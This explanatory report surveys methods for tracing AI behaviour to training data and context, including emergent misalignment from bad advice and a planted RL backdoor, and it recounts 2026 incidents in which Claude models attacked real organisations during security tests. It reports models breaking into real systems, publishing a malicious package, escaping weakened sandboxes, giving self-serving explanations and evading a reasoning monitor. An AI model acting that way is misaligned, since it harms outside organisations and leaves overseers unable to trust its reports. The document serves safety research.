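Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their results, which took about 5,700 GPU hours. That was feasible because each model had only 67 million parameters. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models takes about 20,000 GPU hours and costs $35,000.

If misalignment rates varied between seeds as much as in the example above, a researcher would need about ten unpaired runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. At that price, the 20 models would cost about $700,000 and let the researcher answer one question about one body of text.

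Starting both arms from the same partly trained model takes much less compute. The midtraining of Tice and colleagues used only 9% of the total tokens, so several pairs of midtraining runs would take less compute than training one new model. But this measures only the effect of text added late in training. In their experiments, when the effect was measured before post-training, documents added late usually had a larger effect than the same kind of documents spread throughout training, so the result would not apply to text included from the beginning.

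Researchers can also experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over. Dai and colleagues cite Khaddaj and others, who found that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways. They also cite Grosse and others, who found that the most influential text for larger models shared less wording with the test. Experiments on a small model may therefore correctly show that a body of text matters but miss some of the indirect evidence a larger model would use.

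Some questions cannot be answered with a small model. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained on only 68 million tokens, even the model with the full data chose correctly on just 34% of the pairs testing words like "anymore". It had not learned the rule, so removing examples could not reveal where a model learns it from. The models of Tice and colleagues could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the test used simple choices between two actions. Their results are evidence about which action a model picks when someone describes a situation to it. Testing whether the same text affects what a capable agent does over hundreds of steps would require models that can act as agents.

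## Estimating the influence of training examples without retraining

Measuring the effect of every training example by retraining would take one extra training run per example. An influence function instead uses a single trained model to estimate how retraining without a given example would change the model's behaviour. Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and others applied it to large language models in 2023.

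### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss on n examples as small as possible. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter increases, so it measures how sharply the average loss curves near its minimum.

The derivation, as Sindlinger and colleagues set it out, goes as follows:

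1. Give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.
2. At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero.
3. A small change in ε adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient. The parameters have to shift until the total gradient is zero again, which requires a shift of −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.
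4. Setting ε to −1/n gives a shift of (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Let z′ be the query, meaning the output that someone wants to explain. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient predicts the change in its loss.

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. Dropping it leaves

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ᵀ means that the entries of the two lists are multiplied in pairs and added up. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z helped the model produce that output. A negative score means that z made the output less likely. Koh and Liang's version has the opposite sign because it describes giving an example more weight, so anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which convention each one follows.

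### A case with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which it uses to predict the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for x is θ − x, which is −6 for the number 10. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ does. The formula predicts that removing 10 shifts θ by

(1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true shift is −2. The formula gives only −1.5 because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers. Removing one number removes a quarter of that curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining ¾ gives −2.

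With a million examples, this error would almost vanish for a single removal, but it would remain for the removal of a large group. If both 3 and 10 are removed, adding their predicted shifts gives −1.25. The remaining numbers, 1 and 2, have a mean of 1.5, so the true shift is −2.5, twice as large.

Another error appears when the formula predicts a change in loss. If the query is the number 2, its loss and gradient are both 2 when θ is 4. The predicted change from removing 10 is (1/4) × 2 × (−6) = −3, which would leave a loss of −1, although a squared loss can't be negative. The true change is −2. The formula approximates the loss curve with a straight line, so it works best for small changes.

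### Approximating the curvature of a large model

The larger of the two model sizes that Sindlinger and colleagues used has about 356 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 127 million billion entries and take up about 500,000 terabytes. Even storing one full gradient for each of several million sentences would be impractical.

They therefore compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by random matrices, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. They also scale every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't top every ranking. The score then becomes a cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

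If the loss curves a hundred times more sharply along one parameter than along another, the same push moves the first parameter only a hundredth as far. The three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared differ in how they account for curvature.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing: it treats the curvature as equal in every direction | None |
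| TrackStar | A summary of how the compressed gradients vary | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | An estimate for each layer, split into two small matrices | One pass over the training data, with larger matrices |

TrackStar calculates its summary of the curvature from the gradients of both training examples and queries. It then gives less weight to the directions that dominate the queries, because a feature that all the queries share cannot explain any particular one. However, the summary only loosely matches the true curvature.

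K-FAC is closer to the Hessian in theory. It ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it therefore needs two tables with about 18 million entries in total, instead of one with about 18 trillion. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects part of the error with another pass over the data, but it hardly changed the rankings in the tests.

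### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. If it is flat in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a positive constant to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Bae and others showing that such fixes change what the score estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing an example and retraining.

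The formula also uses only the final parameters, so it doesn't account for whether an example came early or late in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one example would depend on the random seed. These are good reasons to doubt the scores, but a formula based on false assumptions can still rank examples usefully, so researchers have to test it.

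### Whether the scores find the right sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on their pairs of models, one trained with the sentences that had a certain property and one without them. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the first model had learned the answer from the removed sentences. For each item, they then scored about five million training sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

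To focus on the property being tested, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test item from its influence on the correct one. For example, "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ only in the pronoun, so most of the influence of their shared words cancels out.

The table shows the average share of the top ten that had the property, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

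| Property | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("few cars") | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best for all four grammatical properties. TrackStar was best for facts, with K-FAC close behind. The best results for facts were only 35% on a general collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

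The low scores for facts may partly reflect the test items. The filtered Wikipedia model gained some facts and lost others, so some of the losses were probably due to chance, and no method could trace those losses to the removed sentences.

Keyword search, which needs no access to the model, did surprisingly well. The researchers used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. For reflexive pronouns, all of BM25's top ten sentences had the property, compared with 30.3% of K-FAC's. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on questions but did worse than the best influence method on the other properties and on facts.

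The perfect score probably reflects the test more than it reflects influence. Once the shared words cancel out, only "himself" remains, and a search for "himself" finds sentences with reflexive pronouns. The same subtraction hurts keyword search on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country, so a sentence about France that never mentions Paris can rank as highly as one that mentions both. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

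A sentence without the property may also have influenced the model. Most of K-FAC's other top-ranked sentences for grammar were related in some way, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". Misra and Mahowald's grammar experiments showed that models can learn from such indirect evidence, so counting these sentences as mistakes probably understates the method's accuracy.

Of the Wikipedia sentences K-FAC ranked highest for facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some of this may be real influence, since training on many sentences about a city makes a model more likely to name it. But 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

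This experiment removed the whole set of sentences at once before retraining. It supports the claim that the model learned the property from that set, but it does not test the score of any particular sentence. To test the scores, researchers have to use them to choose which examples to remove, then train again.

### Why some bad advice has more effect

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran this kind of test on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave in other situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, on topics ranging from household emergencies to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated the answers from 0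 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned.

Computing an influence score requires a gradient for the behaviour as a whole. The researchers combined the gradients of many sampled answers, giving aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs so that features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

They removed a fifth of the career advice using different methods and retrained the model 12 times for each method, varying the starting values and the order of the data.

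| Advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The most harmful fifth, according to a safety classifier | No significant change |
| The least harmful fifth, according to the same classifier | About 47% |

Random removal had almost no effect, so the changes must come from which examples the researchers removed, not from having fewer of them. Removing the least influential examples raised the rate, even though training on those examples alone still made the model misaligned. These seem to be weak examples that dilute stronger ones.

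The researchers also sorted the examples by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. Across the ten models, the misalignment rate generally rose with the influence scores. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential. The plain gradient comparison worked almost as well as EK-FAC.

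The least influential examples seem to teach the narrow task less well, which probably accounts for part of the drop in broader misbehaviour. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full set.

The rest of the pattern is unexplained. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate how wrong, potentially harmful, subtle and confident the advice was, and how vulnerable the user was. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and overconfident, but the correlation was only moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it did not predict influence well either.

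The most influential examples also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally had less effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. A developer therefore cannot calculate the scores once and reuse them for every model.

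### Scoring a concept instead of an output

An output contains many details unrelated to the behaviour someone wants to explain. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model output that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. For that output, an ordinary influence function pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

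Concept Influence replaces the loss on the output with the strength of a concept inside the model. Researchers first find a direction, v, in the activity of one layer that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". For an input x′, the strength of the concept is

f(x′) = vᵀ a(x′)

where a(x′) is the layer's activity. The score for a training example is then

∇f(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Under the earlier sign convention, a negative score now marks an example that contributed to the trait, because removing it would weaken the concept. For the answer about revenge, this method pointed to training examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

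Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic. The researchers ranked the examples, removed some, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. On all four datasets, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at separating the examples that made the answers more evil from the others.

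A shortcut called Vector Filter skips gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time needed to estimate the Hessian. Vector Filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, presumably because a wrong sum does not look evil even if training on it makes a model behave worse.

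The shortcut did best on a dataset of real conversations between people and assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The difference in evil scores is small, and part of it may come from training on less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data.

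Scoring a concept works only if researchers know what they are looking for and can find a direction that represents it. If the direction also responds to something else, such as violent subject matter, the ranking will favour examples about that subject. The retraining results are therefore better evidence for the method than the apparent relevance of its top examples.

### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

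*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether influence methods can find the rollouts (attempts made during reinforcement learning) that taught a model a planted behaviour. The test uses the BehaviorTrace toolkit and a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The behaviour was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". A few supervised examples first taught the model a link between the two. Reinforcement learning then ran for 1,000 steps. At each step the model wrote answers (rollouts) in groups of four, and training made those with above-average rewards for their group more likely. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An influence method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

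In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without such rollouts reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three pairs of runs, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts had no effect. That setup gave the bonus throughout training, so these results support the main experiment only indirectly.

The influence methods identified the training steps in which the model was learning, but could not distinguish which rollouts in those steps had received the bonus. Between 38% and 42% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received it, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. In this form of reinforcement learning, a group in which every answer gets the same reward has no effect on the model. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so it produced large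 gradients in the steps where it applied.

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new answers from a saved version of the model because the logs did not contain the original text. By then, 82% to 93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. The average probability the model gave to an answer's tokens, a measure of fluency, predicted whether the answer contained the word at least as well as any gradient method did.

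The table gives fluency-corrected results as AUC values, where 0.5 is chance. "Direction" measures how closely a rollout's gradient matches the gradient for producing the planted word, and "size" does not take the behaviour into account.

| Training run | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| Second | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Third | 0.629 | 0.737 |

When Nautiyal sampled new answers from the model used in the second run, the value fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly different from chance. Someone who had seen only the second run would have concluded that the direction of the gradient reveals the planted behaviour.

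In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. This suggests that scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole answers, in which a few important tokens have little weight. A target built by placing the word at the start of a reply did not work, and in one run it pointed the opposite way.

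Nautiyal also found a serious bug in an earlier version of the software, which used only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and did not include the planted word. The software still scored and ranked the rollouts, so a ranking alone did not show that the method could detect the behaviour.

The experiment used one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts, so the experiment leaves open how useful influence methods are for behaviours with no recognisable wording, where they are most needed. It does show that a method can look four times better than chance without detecting the behaviour.

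### How far the methods agree

If several methods with different weaknesses gave the same ranking, that would be some reason to trust it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity measured by a separate text-comparison model, and shared words.

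In the first comparison, which used whole rankings, those from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from text-comparison models. Even within each family, agreement was often only moderate.

They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text-comparison models.

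Schoenegger and Roth found that plain gradient methods predicted the choices of a method that includes the Hessian quite well, although the full rankings had almost no correlation on average. They conclude that the Hessian changes the scores but keeps the information about which document matters more. However, their test fits a separate, possibly negative weight for each query, so a perfectly reversed ranking also counts as predictable. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agreed on some queries and gave roughly opposite rankings on others. If so, a developer who used one in place of the other could remove helpful examples and keep harmful ones.

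The comparison doesn't show which method is right, because it didn't include retraining without the top-ranked documents. Agreement within a family is weak evidence that its methods are right, since related methods can make the same mistake. Disagreement between families doesn't prove that either is useless, because each may detect a different kind of influence.

### When a score supports a causal claim

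An influence score predicts what would happen after retraining. It supports a causal claim once researchers have tested similar predictions and found them accurate. The most direct test is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain with several seeds. This should change the behaviour more than removing the same number of examples chosen at random or by a simple rule, such as keyword search or gradient size. If the simple rule works just as well, the removed examples may still be a cause of the behaviour, but the influence score has added nothing.

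Paulo and colleagues' experiment meets most of this standard. It supports the claim that the most influential fifth of the career advice, about 1,180 examples, added about 5 percentage points to OLMo's misalignment rate when combined with the rest of the data. It does not show that those examples were the main cause, because about 40% of answers were still misaligned without them. It also does not establish the effect of any single example, because a ranking can identify an influential group overall while misplacing many of its members.

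A full retraining test is often too expensive for pretraining data, so researchers can use influence scores to shortlist documents and test them on a smaller model or late in training. Until then, they can reasonably say that a document is a candidate, or that a particular method ranks it highly. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that treating a ranking as proof could lead to unfair blame or to paying the wrong people for the use of their work.

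A document with a low score may still have influenced the model, because another source that teaches the same thing can hide its effect. To rule that out, researchers would have to remove the document and any such sources, then retrain the model.

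## Finding causes in prompts, tools and surroundings

Researchers can measure the effect of a file, a web page or a sentence in the prompt without retraining the model.

### Replaying a run with one input changed

A replay starts from a saved state, which includes the text the model had received up to a certain step and the files and programs it could act on. Researchers run the model from that state many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. They then remove or replace one input and repeat the process. The difference between the two rates estimates the input's counterfactual effect.

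Suppose an agent deleted a customer's folder after reading a note. In 100 continuations from the step before the deletion, the agent deletes the folder 60 times. In another 100 with the note blanked out, it deletes the folder 15 times. The note's estimated effect is an increase of 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 57. This estimate applies only to this step of this run. More continuations would narrow the interval but would not show how the agent behaves after a different history.

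The starting step also determines what the replay measures. If the prompt contains a false statement, the agent may repeat it in its notes for 60 steps. A replay from step 60 that corrects only the prompt leaves those notes in place, so it misses most of the statement's effect. Replaying from the beginning measures the whole effect, but the agent may rarely reach the same situation again.

Editing the text can itself change behaviour, so researchers need a control in which they insert something neutral of about the same length. Live websites are also a problem because researchers cannot return them to an earlier state. When Anthropic replayed several steps at a time, it had a Claude model invent the tool results, and it warns that these invented results cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment.

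### Scoring many passages at once

An agent's context may hold hundreds of passages, and replaying a long task without each of them would take too long. Context attribution is a quicker method for a narrower purpose. It estimates how much each passage raised the probability of a response that the model has already given. The approach goes back to *ContextCite* (2024), and *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

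1. Split the context into sources, such as sentences or documents.
2. Make several copies of the context and remove a random selection of sources from each.
3. Run the model once on each copy to find the probability p of the original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present:

predicted log-odds = w₀ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

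Here vⱼ is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wⱼ is that source's score. The fitting method, Lasso, sets small weights to exactly zero. It needs relatively few copies when only a few sources matter, and *ContextCite* found that this is usually the case. In tests on news summaries and factual questions, the paper counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a sentence by at least a factor of two.

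Removing sources in random groups can reveal causes that one-at-a-time removal misses. Suppose a web page and a stored memory each contain an instruction for an agent to send a report to the same address, and either one is enough to raise the probability of sending it from 10% to 90%. Removing one changes nothing, so both would score zero. If each source is independently removed from half the copies, an ordinary linear fit gives each a weight of about 2.2, half the total rise in log-odds. The fit still predicts a 25% chance of sending the report with neither source present, instead of the actual 10%, because adding two weights cannot represent a case in which either source is enough.

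Later methods reduce the computation. *AttriBoT* speeds up one-at-a-time removal, for instance by testing large blocks of text before the sentences inside them, or by using a smaller model as a stand-in. Smaller stand-ins matched the original model's scores less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. These weights can mislead because some attention heads, the components that compute them, focus on passages that seem unrelated to the response. The method uses ablations to learn how much each head should count, and can then score new responses without more ablations.

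These methods all keep the response fixed, so a high score for a web page means that the page made those particular words more likely. Without the page, the agent might still have caused the same harm through a different series of actions. For a run of a thousand steps, the scores are most useful for choosing which inputs to test by replay.

### Three incidents in Anthropic's security tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's computers.

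The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using, had noticed.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%. This is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them, because Anthropic selected runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. The models also reached different conclusions about where they were.

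| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was a real company, which in at least two runs it took to be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet might be real, then that it was simulated | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them |
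| Internal research model (one run) | The internet was a replica, then that one target was a real company | Broke into that company's systems, but stopped once it recognised the company |

The newest model was the only one that stopped. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different task, so the model and its surroundings changed together. Opus 4.7, for example, was the only one whose fictional target shared a name with a real company.

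A later replay weakened the case for optimism. Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

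In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it eventually broke into an outsider's system. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

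### Testing a model's own explanation

Anthropic said in its July report that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, acknowledging that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said.

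A model's explanation can reveal what its actions do not, but it is also another output of the same model. It may leave out factors that affected the action or justify a choice the model had already made. The explanation can also depend on how someone asks. In 75% of samples, Opus 4.7 said it had authorization. When researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

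Researchers can test an explanation by working out what it predicts and replaying the run. Opus 4.7's explanation was that the company was real but had agreed to take part. If so, more evidence that the company was real should make no difference, while evidence that it had not given permission should. That is roughly what happened:

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
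|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| A notice from the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A prohibition from the operator | 0% |

There was less support for Mythos 5's explanation that it had continued because it thought the internet was simulated. If that were the only reason, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop. Researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of all continuations, as before.

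An explicit line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Its stated belief therefore had some relevance. The line may have removed the model's remaining doubt, or the model may have treated it as a warning. Stating the same fact less conspicuously could help distinguish these explanations.

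The surrounding context also seems to have affected how Mythos 5 interpreted tool results. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result without that context, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in its reasoning in only three cases, or about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But the original model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, which is hard to explain only by the lack of a direct question.

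Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, the tools' output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the output can be made up.

Accepting a model's explanation can also weaken monitoring. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions in the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

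### What the setup contributed

The open connection was necessary for the harm to real organisations. It does not explain why the models used the connection as they did, and several other features of the tests may have contributed.

The false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to interpret real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. This is a sensible precaution, but the replays did not directly compare the two wordings.

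To test the effect of the missing limits on scope, researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the message came immediately before its next action, and in none without the message. The figure fell to 55% with one turn between the message and the action, and to 40% with three.

In July, Anthropic had thought that clear limits in the original prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The fading effect gives reason to doubt this, since Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. However, the researchers inserted their reminder after the model had begun to act outside its task. A limit stated at the start might have stopped it from doing so, but only a replay from the beginning could test this.

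Another likely cause was that the internal model had no accepted way to give up. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model could not complete its task. When researchers rewrote the instructions to let the model give up without penalty if the environment failed, it did so every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. This is good evidence that being unable to either finish or give up contributed to the incident. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge has a solution.

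### What training contributed

The blogger thezvi argues in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the important failure was one of alignment, because a model fails when it tries to attack something it should know is real, whether or not the attempt succeeds. In its July report, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure. In September, it attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintained that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Misalignment and poor isolation can both be necessary causes, so evidence for one does not count against the other.

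To study how the models themselves contributed to the behaviour, Anthropic gave different models the same transcript and let each take the next turn. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of continuations, and the newer Claude Opus 5 declined in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never declined when it continued the internal model's transcript, so either transcript alone would be a misleading guide to how cautious it is in general. The test also made each model continue from actions it might never have taken itself.

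A broader comparison supports the view that differences between the models matter. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The output from Mythos 5.2 also expressed more suspicion that the model was being tested, which could account for part of the improvement.

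Such comparisons cannot identify which part of training is responsible, because successive models differ in many ways. Anthropic therefore trained an Opus model on 80 reinforcement-learning environments that allowed it to score well by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

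An automated classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it, so training does not seem to have encouraged such reasoning overall. But in some computer-use tasks that had no working solution, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website was fake. The website was fake, as in much of this kind of training, and Anthropic suggests that models may therefore assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

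Anthropic had also trained Mythos 5 without some environments that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. Researchers later took a version saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more of these environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. However, Mythos 5's training had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions, which could explain part of the difference if the comparison model's training did not.

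Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were involved. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. As of early November 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter METR review that relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. METR also published a report in November on how Anthropic uses AI in its research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the investigation.

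### An experiment to separate the causes

Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies them independently. Researchers could change four things:

- whether the prompt claims that there is no internet access
- whether it states which systems are in scope
- whether the task has a solution
- whether the model's training included the environments that reward stopping

This gives 16 combinations. Every run should start from the beginning, and every model should get the same tasks. The two kinds of model should come from the same saved version and differ in nothing else. Each kind should be trained several times to allow for chance.

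It is harder to make the surroundings real without putting anyone at risk. When Anthropic rebuilt the incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where its reasoning correctly described the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Such a test cannot establish what a model would do if it mistook real surroundings or real people for fake ones.

One solution would be to connect the agent to a few real websites through a proxy that allows only approved read requests. The proxy would block and record the first attempt to do anything else, and the run would then end. The connection would be real, and researchers could count the attempt without letting it reach anyone. They would learn less about what the agent does next, but that is acceptable if they want to find out what causes the first attempt.

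The experiment would need many runs. With 150 runs per combination and harmful behaviour in about 30% of them, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points for one rate and 5.3 points for the difference between two. Researchers must combine four rates to find out whether two causes strengthen each other, which raises the standard error to about 7.5 points. Covering all 16 combinations would take 2,400 runs, and the runs in the actual incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Testing two suspected causes first would be more practical.

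### Dividing credit between causes that act together

Suppose researchers test a training intervention, A, which rewards cheating, and a prompt statement, B, which claims that nothing in the environment is real. They measure how often the agent behaves harmfully, with these invented results:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 12% |
| With A | 10% | 60% |

By itself, A adds 8 percentage points and B adds 10. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 20%. It is actually 60%, and the difference is the interaction:

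60 − 10 − 12 + 2 = 40 points.

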